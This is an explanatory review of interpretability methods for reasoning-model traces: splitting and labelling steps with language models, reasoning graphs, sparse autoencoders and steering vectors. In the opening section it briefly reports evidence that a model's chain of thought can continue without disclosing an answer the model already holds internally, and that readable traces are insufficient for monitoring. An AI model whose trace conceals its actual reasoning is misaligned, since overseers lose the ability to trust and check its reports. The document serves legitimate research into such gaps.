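# Interpreting language-model reasoning: step extraction, sparse autoencoders and sentence-level counterfactual analysis

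## Reasoning traces and the interpretability tools applied to them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Its chain of thought for one problem is called a trace. Interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output, usually by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers built most interpretability tools before reasoning models existed, to explain how a model arrives at a single next word. But a trace runs to thousands of words, and each depends on the ones before it. Since early 2025, several groups have tried to adapt these tools to traces or develop new ones.

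### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens, passes it through a stack of layers and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. One run through the stack is a forward pass. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

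$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's question, $M$ is one forward pass together with the draw of a token, and $\oplus$ means "append". The loop runs until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can lead to different traces and different answers on different runs.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board before each reset. Anything the person will need later has to go on the board. In practice, the software also stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole sequence for every token. Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in this cache from the tokens. This stops being true if a researcher alters the model's internals partway through a trace,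 because the cache keeps the altered values and later passes read them.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) put an upper limit on how much serial computation a model can do per token without using its reasoning trace. They break the network into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the longest chain in which each operation has to wait for the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the chain is at most 11,662 operations per token at the maximum input length, and doubling that length adds only 20. These operations are far smaller than anything a person would call a step of reasoning. A computation that needs a longer chain has to pass through the trace.

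Even a perfect account of one forward pass explains very little of a trace, because it shows why one token followed from the text so far without explaining that earlier text. Yet most interpretation methods work at this scale, attributing individual predictions to particular tokens or internal values, as *GraphGhost* (2025) observes. A model runs a separate forward pass for each token it writes, and DeepSeek-R1, the best-known open reasoning model of 2025, wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on a set of mathematics competitions and more than 18,000 for the hardest problems.

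Levy and colleagues argue against relying on a reasoning trace alone, without examining the model's internals. They consider a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number follows from all the earlier ones. The program writes down 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 on its way to 42. It needs every one of those numbers, but the list does not reveal the rule. A second program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well. The argument shows only that a trace could mislead, and Levy and colleagues allow that training on human text may push models towards using words in their ordinary sense.

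*Reasoning Theater* (2026) also provides direct evidence of a gap between a model's trace and its internal state. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal values) could identify an answer the model was already confident in, while the trace continued without disclosing it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that a readable chain of thought is not enough for trustworthy interpretability without further checks, though they would keep it for communication and monitoring.

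### Base, distilled and RL-trained models

Reasoning models are trained in different ways, and a finding about one kind may not hold for another. The base model is the model before any reasoning training. An RL-trained model learns to reason through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate traces written by a stronger reasoning model.

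The Chinese company DeepSeek produced all three. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was enclosed in tags, but not on the content of the reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, while its traces grew longer and used the word "wait" more often. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same trace. For R1 itself, the company therefore added fine-tuning on readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. R1's traces are readable partly because DeepSeek trained for readability, so a trace that is easy to read may not be a transparent record of the model's reasoning.

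DeepSeek then used R1 to produce 800,000 samples and fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on them, in sizes from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These distilled models had no reinforcement learning stage. They soon became the standard subjects for interpretability work, mostly for practical reasons. According to *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, the full R1 is difficult for most independent researchers to run. The distilled models are much smaller, and their weights are public. They also have what *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calls standard dense backbones, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters, whereas R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Researchers can also compare each distilled model with the public model it was fine-tuned from. DeepSeek had written that the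 smaller models should help research into the mechanisms behind long chains of thought.

Distilled models are convenient, but they learned to imitate R1's writing and were not rewarded for reaching correct answers. When a distilled model writes "wait", the word may mark a real change in its reasoning or just be a habit copied from R1. Distillation and reinforcement learning (RL) produce visibly different models. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares models built from the same 32-billion-parameter base, and a model distilled on just 920 examples wrote significantly longer responses than the RL-trained models and outscored them. A model's name doesn't always show how it was trained. Of the four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), three are distilled, including Qwen3-8B, and only GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason directly through RL.

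### Activations, directions and steering

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes traces that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, from a distilled model with 48 layers, so an average trace has about 200,000 activations.

To make sense of such vectors, researchers usually assume that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations where the property occurs and subtract the average where it does not:

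$$u = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{property present}) - \text{mean}(a \mid \text{property absent})$$

If the average activation were (3, 1) in passages where a model abandons an approach and (1, 1) elsewhere, the difference would be (2, 0), so the two averages would differ only in the first coordinate.

A direction found in this way is only a correlate of the behaviour, so researchers use steering to test whether it has a causal effect. During generation, they add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations, so that $a$ becomes $a + cu$, and look at what the model writes. A direction computed for this purpose is called a steering vector. If adding it makes the behaviour more frequent and subtracting it makes the behaviour rarer, the direction has a causal effect on the output. It is harder to tell whether the model relies on that direction without steering, because a large enough change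 to the activations can alter the output for many reasons.

Someone who intervenes on a model also needs a measure of how much has changed. The usual choice is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives two possible answers with probabilities of 50% and 50%, and after some change with 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the first distribution to the second is 0.51, but in the opposite direction it is 0.37, so the order matters. The measure works for any outcomes that have probabilities, and studies of reasoning models use it at very different scales. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning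 in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, apply it to next-token predictions, while Bogdan and colleagues also apply it to the final answers of many complete runs. A large divergence at one scale need not mean a large divergence at the other; for example, swapping "so" for "therefore" changes the next token but probably not the final answer or anything else.

### Sparse autoencoders

Subtracting averages works only for a property that someone has already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a dictionary of directions from the activations, without labels, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of those directions. A feature is one direction in the dictionary together with how strongly it is active.

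The reason for wanting a dictionary is that single neurons are hard to interpret. The survey by Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mentions a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The common explanation is superposition: a model represents more properties than it has neurons, and so spreads each property over many neurons at once. An SAE tries to undo the mixing by having many more dictionary entries than the activation has numbers. Its encoder turns an activation $z$ into a list of strengths $h$, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat z$:

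$$h = \text{ReLU}(zW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat z = hW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The rows of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary directions, and the $b$ terms are constants that the SAE learns. Training minimises the loss

$$L = \|z - \hat z\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i h_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds a penalty of $\alpha$ per unit of strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. Without this penalty, the SAE could reconstruct its input well but fail to separate it into distinct features.

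A small example shows how the two terms conflict. Ignoring the constants, suppose the activation is (2, 1), the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and $\alpha$ is 0.3.

| Directions in use | Strengths | Total strength | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| (0.8, 0.6) alone | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.67 and 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 | 0.70 |

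The single direction reconstructs the activation less well than the obvious pair, but its total loss is lower because using 0.8 units less strength reduces the penalty by more than the error adds. It does not beat the mixed pair, which reconstructs the activation exactly and still has a fairly small penalty. If the penalty per unit of strength rises above 1.2, however, the single direction has the lowest loss of the three. So whether a researcher sees one feature or two in this activation depends partly on the penalty the researcher chose.

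The penalty also distorts the strengths. The loss for the mixed pair falls further, to 0.675, if both strengths drop by about 0.08, even though this introduces a small error. Shu and colleagues call this systematic underestimate shrinkage bias. One remedy is the TopK SAE, which drops the penalty, keeps only the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The researcher then has to choose K.

The features an SAE learns are directions without labels, so researchers usually name a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active. They can also steer the model by raising or lowering the feature's strength. An SAE of this kind is awkward to apply to a reasoning trace because it processes one token's activation at a time, while a line of reasoning spans hundreds of tokens.

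### The position in mid-2025

*Thought Anchors*, published by Bogdan and colleagues in June 2025, said there had been little work adapting interpretability methods to reasoning models. The two exceptions it named were the steering vectors that Venhoff and colleagues had derived for behaviours such as backtracking, and the SAEs that Goodfire had trained on the full R1. The list omitted a March 2025 SAE study of reasoning features by Galichin and colleagues, cited in *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), and older work on the components that carry information between steps, cited in *Thought Anchors* itself. The literature was small, and it had not settled two questions on which the methods still differ.

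Interpreting a reasoning trace requires choosing a unit of analysis. Steering vectors and ordinary SAEs start from tokens because the model produces activations at each token. Bogdan and colleagues argue for sentences. A sentence is more coherent than a token, is less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps, and often matches a step that a language model identifies when asked to divide a trace. Still, nobody has a definition of a step that works in general. DeepSeek ran into this problem when it tried to reward its models for individual steps and found it hard to define a fine-grained step.

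Evidence also differs in whether it comes from correlation or intervention. Finding a feature that is active wherever a model checks its arithmetic shows only a correlation, as does finding a sentence that later tokens attend to heavily. Bogdan and colleagues warn that attention weights do not measure causes. A plausible reading of the text is weaker evidence still. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines whether the wording of a step even encodes how much the step matters to the answer. To identify causes, a researcher has to change something and observe the result, whether by steering the model, blocking attention to a sentence, or replacing the sentence and letting the model rewrite the rest. Blocking attention puts the model in a condition that did not occur in training, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge, and this disruption may account for part of the effect. Replacing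 a sentence with another that the model could have written avoids this problem but does not show which activations carried the effect.

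## Splitting a trace into steps and labelling them with a language model

Researchers have to decide where a step begins and ends before they can study what it does. Most studies use a similar pipeline, which cuts the trace into pieces, merges pieces that belong together, labels each step with a function such as recalling a fact or checking a result, and sometimes records which earlier steps it depends on. Researchers usually use a language model for much of this work because traces are long and a study may need hundreds of them.

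### Cutting the trace

The simplest method is to cut wherever a fixed marker appears. Bogdan and colleagues cut at the end of each sentence. *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) cuts at line breaks, and *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cuts at blank lines. In *LCoT-GV*, Jaulmes and Alam (2026) instead cut at common words such as "So", "Actually", "Let's" and "Wait", because these words signal a logical transition. They consider the resulting steps more coherent than the text between blank lines, but they did not measure the difference.

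None of these rules uses the meaning of the text, so the steps depend partly on how a model formats it. Xiong and colleagues found that reasoning models insert blank lines so often that splitting at them leaves many pieces that make little sense alone. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, group neighbouring pieces into larger steps and give each step a title. Its groupings could vary between runs, so they collected several for each trace, scored them and kept the best. A grouping scored well if the pieces within a step were similar in meaning, neighbouring steps were dissimilar, and the steps had roughly the expected length.

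The expected length depends on the number of pieces. For a trace with $M$ pieces, Xiong and colleagues set a target number of steps

$$K_{target} = \min(\max(3, \lceil\sqrt{M}\,\rceil), 30)$$

and divide the length of the trace by it. A trace with 100 pieces has a target of 10 steps. On the length criterion, a grouping into 10 steps scores 1, a grouping into 12 scores 0.83, and a grouping into 5 scores zero. If the same reasoning had only 25 pieces, the target would be 5. The number of steps in the final analysis therefore depends partly on how many blank lines the model wrote.

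Other researchers let a language model choose the boundaries. Venhoff and colleagues gave GPT-4o a whole trace and told it to mark and label spans in one pass, splitting a sentence if it contained more than one behaviour. Bogdan and colleagues cite this work and a 2025 paper by Arcuschin and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, to support using sentences, but don't say how often sentences match the extracted steps.

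Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use the smallest units, splitting traces for logic puzzles into atomic claims such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9". One sentence can contain several claims, and stating just the solution of a standard Sudoku takes 81 claims.

### Assigning functions

To decide on their labels, Venhoff and colleagues read 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o. They settled on six behaviours:

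- initialization, in which the model restates the task and gives its first thoughts
- deduction, in which it draws a conclusion from its current approach
- knowledge augmentation, in which it brings in outside facts
- example testing, in which it tries out a case to check a hypothesis
- uncertainty estimation, in which it states how sure it is
- backtracking, in which it abandons its approach for another

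The labels were mainly for computing steering vectors, but counting them also allowed a comparison between distilled and ordinary models. On 100 tasks, five distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per response, and five ordinary models from the same families wrote 14.4. The distilled models spent a larger share of their sentences on backtracking, uncertainty and example testing, and a smaller share on adding knowledge. The shares for initialization and deduction were similar. The distilled models' longer responses do not explain these differences, because the comparison uses shares rather than totals.

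The 27.6 sentences may cover only the beginning of many traces. Venhoff and colleagues report limiting each response to 1,000 tokens. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues analysed averaged about 29 tokens per sentence. At that rate, 27.6 sentences would be roughly 800 tokens, close to the limit. One annotated response in Venhoff and colleagues' appendix, about the probability of drawing two hearts, stops after counting the possible hands, before calculating the probability. If backtracking is more common later in a trace, the counts would underestimate it.

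Bogdan and colleagues adapted this scheme to mathematics and expanded it to eight categories. They gave GPT-4o the problem and the numbered sentences of a trace to label, and allowed it to answer "unknown" if no category fitted. The table gives each category's frequency in 20 traces from a distilled 14-billion-parameter model, and its closest, though approximate, match among the six behaviours.

| Category | What the sentence does | Share of sentences | Closest of the six behaviours |
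|---|---|---|---|
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates expressions | 32.7% | Deduction |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail of the problem | 20.1% | Knowledge augmentation |
| Plan generation | States or decides on a plan | 15.5% | None |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses confusion, re-evaluates or backtracks | 14.0% | Uncertainty estimation, backtracking |
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | 2.4% | Initialization |
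| Final answer emission | States the answer | 0.7% | None |
| Result consolidation | Summarises intermediate results | 14.6% together with self checking | Deduction |
| Self checking | Verifies earlier steps | 14.6% together with result consolidation | Example testing, in part |

These frequencies come from 10 difficult mathematics problems. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. A model working on easy problems might express much less uncertainty.

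### One trace under two schemes

The five sentences below are an invented trace of a model working out the area of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13. The labels show how an annotator could reasonably apply each scheme.

| | Sentence | Six behaviours | Eight categories | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the area of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13. | Initialization | Problem setup | – |
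| 2 | The area is half the base times the height. | Knowledge augmentation | Fact retrieval | – |
| 3 | I'll take 13 as the base and work out the height. | Deduction | Plan generation | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Wait, 5² + 12² = 13², so there is a right angle and I can use the two short sides instead. | Deduction, then backtracking | Active computation or uncertainty management | 1, 3 |
| 5 | The area is 5 × 12 ÷ 2 = 30. | Deduction | Active computation or final answer emission | 2, 4 |

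Sentence 3 states a plan, but planning is not one of the six behaviours. The closest label is deduction, so a study using this scheme would average the plan together with ordinary inferences. This could matter a lot, because when Bogdan and colleagues resampled the rest of a trace, planning sentences were among those with the largest effect on the answer.

Sentence 4 contains both a calculation and a change of approach. Venhoff and colleagues' rule splits it in two, so the trace has six steps, with one case of backtracking. Bogdan and colleagues keep the sentence whole. Their prompt permits several labels per sentence, but their analysis uses only one, so either the calculation or the change of approach is not counted. Sentence 5 is also ambiguous, because Bogdan and colleagues' definition of final answer emission includes earlier sentences that already contain the final answer.

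The choice of delimiter has an even larger effect on how the example is split. If the model wrote all five sentences as one paragraph, cutting at blank lines would produce a single step. Cutting at "Wait" would produce two, with the fact, the plan and the restatement of the problem in the same step.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed behaviours or labelled ones that weren't there. They give no error rate and suggest using several models or human validation in future work. Their published examples contain some doubtful labels. In the problem about hearts, GPT-4o marked "Let me calculate that:" as initialization, although it comes well into the solution and the prompt limits this label to restating the task and giving initial thoughts.

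GPT-4o had to write out the whole trace again with labels inserted, and it may also have copied the text inexactly. In an example about a riddle whose answer is a map, the labelled version includes sentences about a deforested area and a dry riverbed that do not appear in the response printed above it. Either someone shortened the printed response or GPT-4o added text. If an annotator adds or rewords a sentence, that sentence has no matching tokens in the original trace, so its label has no corresponding activations.

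Bogdan and colleagues tested their labels against the model's activations. They averaged the last-layer activations over each sentence and trained a linear classifier to predict the category GPT-4o had chosen. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.71 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a category's sentences that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that category that are right, and macro-F1 averages this score over the categories. The classifier correctly identified 83% of problem setup sentences and 79% of uncertainty management sentences, but had more trouble separating related categories.

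This is good evidence that the labels are not arbitrary. It is much weaker evidence that a person would agree with them, because the classifier was both trained and tested on GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o labelled every sentence beginning with "wait" as uncertainty management, a classifier could score well by detecting that word.

### Linking the steps

Some researchers also turn the trace into a graph, with steps as nodes and the links between them as edges. They can then measure the shape of the reasoning, such as how often one step leads to several others. Graphs that look alike can have edges that represent quite different things.

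Xiong and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the full list of steps and asked whether, in each pair, the earlier step supports the later one, contradicts it or is independent of it. They repeated this with varied sampling settings and subtracted the share of "contradict" answers from the share of "support" answers. Results of at least 0.4 became an edge of 1, results of −0.3 or below became an edge of −1, and everything between became 0. For example, six "support" answers and one "contradict" answer out of ten would give 0.5, so the steps would be linked. Repetition removes some of the noise, but not the mistakes that DeepSeek-V3 makes consistently.

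Jaulmes and Alam replaced the large language model with a much smaller one trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text entails or contradicts another. The smaller model compares each new step with selected earlier ones, and the strongest matches become edges. This method needs less compute and runs locally, but a step can depend on an earlier one without being entailed by it. For example, a plan to compute a height does not entail the height, although the later calculation clearly carries out the plan.

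Berdoz and colleagues probably do the most careful extraction. They search each trace for claims twice, once using fixed text patterns, with a language model filling in missing details, and once using a language model without patterns. They merge the results, and a language model discards claims that the surrounding text doesn't support. Another model then takes each remaining claim that the trace does not present as tentative, reads the trace only up to that point, and either names one rule by which the claim follows from earlier claims or labels it as simply stated. Finally, a program uses the puzzle's solution to check whether the claims are true, except those that depend on a partly filled board.

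Berdoz and colleagues also inspected 200 of the inferred rule applications by hand and judged 151 (75.5%) fully correct, counting any missing premise as an error. Most of the errors were missing premises rather than invented links. This accuracy rate comes from the researchers' own inspection and does not measure how often two independent annotators would agree. The task was also unusually favourable, because a logic puzzle has explicit rules and the researchers had listed the permitted types of claim and inference in advance. Free-form mathematics would probably be harder.

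Instead of using an annotator, Minegishi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over each line of a trace, at a layer 90% of the way through the network, and sorted the averages from a whole dataset into 200 clusters. Some clusters contain multiplications, others additions, and one contains lines beginning with "wait". Each cluster is a node in a graph, and edges link the clusters in the order they occur in the trace. This method avoids the errors of a labelling model, but the edges show only that one kind of step followed another. A later section covers related work on categories discovered without labels.

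### What the graphs predict

Researchers have tried to link several graph measures to correct answers, with mixed success. Xiong and colleagues tested three reasoning models on difficult science questions, using three kinds of prompt for each model. They measured density (the number of edges relative to the number of possible ones), branching (the share of steps with more than one outgoing edge) and convergence (the share with more than one incoming edge). The correlations with accuracy were 0.68, 0.67 and 0.68, respectively.

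These correlations don't show that a branching trace is more likely to be correct than a linear trace for the same question. Recomputing the branching correlation from the nine rows of the paper's results table gives the same 0.67, so it compares nine averages rather than individual traces. Larger models had both higher accuracy and more branching, and prompts containing worked examples reduced both. In the distilled Llama model, adding concise examples cut branching from 0.564 to 0.252, while accuracy fell by only 3.3 percentage points. Switching to longer examples then barely changed branching, but accuracy fell by another 8.5 points.

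Berdoz and colleagues do compare individual traces, using a measure they call reasoning flow efficiency. They imagine an equal amount of flow starting at each claim with no premises, dividing equally wherever a claim leads to several others, and continuing until it reaches claims that lead nowhere. If $p(v)$ is the share of the total flow passing through claim $v$, the spread of the flow is its entropy $H$, and the efficiency $\eta$ is

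$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v), \qquad \eta = \frac{\log |V| - H}{\log |V| - \log |C^*|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of claims in the graph and $|C^*|$ is the smallest number of claims that states the solution. Suppose there are eight claims and two of them would state the solution. If the flow passes equally through all eight, $\eta$ is 0. If it is as concentrated as an equal division among four claims, $\eta$ is 0.5, and for two it is 1.

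They computed $\eta$ for 85 solved instances of Tents, a puzzle about placing tents beside trees on a grid. $\eta$ was essentially uncorrelated with the number of tokens ($r = -0.05$) and moderately correlated with the share of checkable claims that were true ($r = 0.33$), so it captures something that length does not. In a small comparison of 10 failed traces with 35 successful ones on puzzles of the same sizes, $\eta$ was 57% lower in the failures.

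However, the number of claims predicted their accuracy much better, with a correlation of −0.67, compared with −0.58 for the number of tokens. Berdoz and colleagues argue that both counts mostly reflect difficulty, because harder puzzles produce longer traces and more mistakes. This is plausible but incomplete. Even among puzzles of the same size, the correlation between tokens and accuracy ranged from −0.32 to −0.77, which difficulty can explain only if puzzles of equal size differ considerably in how hard they are.

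The value of $\eta$ also depends on which model extracts the claims. When GPT-5.2 extracted claims from the same trace three times, the average overlap between runs (claims found in both divided by claims found in either) ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, depending on which model wrote the trace. Berdoz and colleagues also tried six extractors and report that $\eta$ varied by only 1.9% between them, but averaging the values in their table for each extractor gives a variation of about 12%. For traces written by Qwen3, the average $\eta$ was 0.15 with GPT-5.2 as the extractor and 0.29, the highest value in the table, with Qwen3 itself. All six extractors gave DeepSeek's traces the lowest $\eta$, so comparisons between the models that wrote the traces seem more reliable than the values themselves.

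Their closest test of the effect of segmentation was to alter finished graphs. Removing a single claim changed $\eta$ by about 13% on the smallest puzzles and under 4% on the largest. Adding four random links changed it by 34% on the smallest and 8% on the largest. A few extraction errors can therefore distort $\eta$ badly for a short trace but have much less effect on a long one.

Minegishi and colleagues compared a distilled 32-billion-parameter model with its base model. The distilled model's graphs contained about five cycles (returns to an earlier cluster after visiting others) per problem. They also had larger diameters (the distance between the two connected clusters that are farthest apart) and a small-world index about six times as high. A graph has a high small-world index if its nodes form tight local groups but remain only a few edges apart. Cycles were more common on harder problems.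 Across four model sizes, the largest model had the greatest diameter and the highest accuracy. Fine-tuning on an improved dataset raised the score on a mathematics competition from 50.0% to 56.7% and also produced larger diameters.

Length could explain part of this, because reasoning models write longer traces, and harder problems make them longer still. If lines fell into the 200 clusters at random, a trace of 20 lines would contain a cycle almost 60% of the time, and a trace of 50 lines almost certainly would. A cycle is also not always a sign of good reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model had cycles in every trace but was less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter model, and Minegishi and colleagues attribute some of its cycles to switching back and forth between languages.

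Jaulmes and Alam tested more directly whether the shape of a graph is informative. They trained a classifier on traces from three reasoning models to predict whether the final answer was correct. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier averaged 77.0% when its input included the meaning of each step, but scored only 53% to 55% on each model when it used just structural information, such as a step's position and number of links. The next table compares the structure-only classifier with one that uses only trace length, on traces from the distilled Qwen 32B model.

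| Benchmark | Structure only | Length only |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 47.8% | 74.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 56.7% | 67.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.5% | 81.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 40.7% | 60.0% |

Length alone did better on every benchmark, as it did for QwQ-32B, the other model with both results. A correlation between a graph measure and accuracy therefore deserves little weight until someone has compared it with trace length. Structure may still be useful, since the graphs may have poor edges, especially in mathematics, where inference models struggle. On MATH, LCoT2Tree, a competing method that has a large language model arrange the trace as a tree, scored 80.8%, against 69.9% for Jaulmes and Alam's full classifier.

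### Links the model may not have used

The main difficulty is that even a perfectly accurate annotation may not describe how the model produced its steps. An annotator links two steps because it judges from the text that one follows from the other, but the model may not have used that connection when it wrote them.

A dependency label can describe the argument correctly without describing how the model got its answer. In the triangle example, any sensible annotator would say that sentence 5 depends on sentence 4, because the calculation uses the right angle. But the triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 is common in textbooks, so a model could have associated it with an area of 30 as soon as it read the question, and would then have written 30 whether or not sentence 4 was there. An annotator could also miss a real dependency, if the model relied on an earlier sentence that no reader would think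 relevant.

Human checking doesn't solve this, because annotators also see only the text. The 151 rule applications that Berdoz and colleagues accepted are good reconstructions of the arguments in the traces. Their puzzle program can confirm that a claim is true, but it can't show what led the model to write it.

The instructions can also create links. Bogdan and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to mark a dependency only when a sentence clearly uses an earlier result, but then to be as comprehensive as possible and make sure that a path leads from earlier sentences to the final answer. An annotator who follows these instructions will find such a path even if the model guessed. Their main findings about how sentences affect each other come from resampling the trace or blocking attention to a sentence, not from these annotations. For the triangle, that would mean replacing sentence 4 and seeing how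 often the model still answers 30.

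## Steering vectors built from labelled steps

Venhoff and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each of their step labels and turned the averages into steering vectors. They then counted how often each behaviour appeared when they added or subtracted its vector.

### From labels to a vector

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, including mathematical logic, probability and lateral thinking. Three distilled models answered them: a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion. The models always chose the most probable next token. GPT-4o then labelled the traces with the six behaviours.

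For each labelled passage, Venhoff and colleagues used the activations of up to 10 tokens, together with the token just before the passage. At that earlier token the model has not yet written any of the behaviour, so its activation may reflect the decision to start. At every layer, they averaged the activations for a behaviour and subtracted the average over the whole dataset:

$$u = \bar a_{behaviour} - \bar a_{dataset}$$

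The dataset average includes the behaviour itself, which changes the length of the vector more than its direction. If the behaviour takes up a fraction $f$ of the tokens, the dataset average is $f\,\bar a_{present} + (1-f)\,\bar a_{absent}$, and so

$$u = (1-f)(\bar a_{present} - \bar a_{absent})$$

This is only approximate here, because Venhoff and colleagues average within each trace first and leave out the later tokens of long passages.

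They then rescaled each vector to the length of the average activation at its layer, so that the vectors for different behaviours would be equally strong:

$$u_{norm} = u \cdot \frac{\|\bar a_{dataset}\|}{\|u\|}$$

Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) for backtracking and (1, 1) for the dataset. The difference is (1, 0), with length 1. Rescaling it to the length of the dataset average, $\sqrt{2}$ or about 1.41, gives (1.41, 0). Adding this vector to the dataset average gives (2.41, 1), which overshoots the backtracking average. The overshoot would be far larger if the two averages were close together.

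*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on simple word tasks, where the steering vectors were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the activations. The vector's direction still mattered in the Llama model, where the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.824 and four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. Steering was more selective in some models than in others.

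### Choosing a layer

This procedure gives a vector for every layer, and Venhoff and colleagues had to pick one. Activation patching is the direct way to test a layer: replace an activation, run the rest of the model and see how the output changes. Repeating this for every layer and every labelled passage is expensive. Attribution patching estimates the result from the gradient, which measures how fast an output measure $L$ changes as each number in the activation $a$ changes:

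$$\Delta L \approx (a_{patch} - a)^T \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Venhoff and colleagues patch by adding the vector $u$ to the activation, so $a_{patch} - a$ is $u$ and the estimate becomes $u^T \, \partial L / \partial a$. One backward pass gives the gradients for all layers. If $u$ is (1.41, 0) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.5), the estimated change is about 0.28. The gradient's second component has no effect because $u$ is zero in that direction. They computed this estimate at the token before each labelled passage and averaged its absolute value over all passages with the same label.

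The paper describes $L$ as a KL divergence between next-token predictions but does not specify which two predictions it compares. They cannot simply be the predictions with and without the vector, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been added. Its gradient there is therefore zero, and every layer would score zero. Because the score ignores the sign, a high score suggests that the vector would change the next token, but not that it would make the behaviour more likely.

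The scores peaked in the middle layers of each model. In Llama they were also high in the first few layers, where the vectors closely resembled entries in the embedding matrix, the table of vectors assigned to tokens before the first layer. Venhoff and colleagues excluded these early layers because such vectors mostly encode particular tokens. They chose layer 12 for every behaviour in Llama, layers 15 to 18 in the smaller Qwen model, and layers 24 to 29 in the larger one.

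### Steering on new tasks

Venhoff and colleagues steered four behaviours: backtracking, uncertainty estimation, example testing and adding knowledge. They left out initialization, which happens once at the start, and deduction, which any language model does. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector increased the share of tokens with the matching label, and subtracting it reduced that share. They describe the effects as consistent across the three models, but show the sizes only in a chart, without numbers.

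They also report no comparison with random vectors, which matters when the added vector is as long as the average activation. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) includes such controls for a backtracking vector derived from a base model. Random noise made the model write "wait" slightly more often, but the backtracking vector had a much larger effect than noise or vectors for other behaviours. This makes it less likely that backtracking is just the model's response to any disturbance.

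Venhoff and colleagues print one full example of steering, in which they apply the vector for adding knowledge to the larger Qwen model on the problem about drawing two hearts. GPT-4o labelled 5 of the 21 passages in the unsteered response as adding knowledge, and 8 of 13 after positive steering. Negative steering reduced the number to 2, but the response then had only 8 passages, so the share of passages barely changed. (The share of tokens, which is what the main test measures, may have fallen.)

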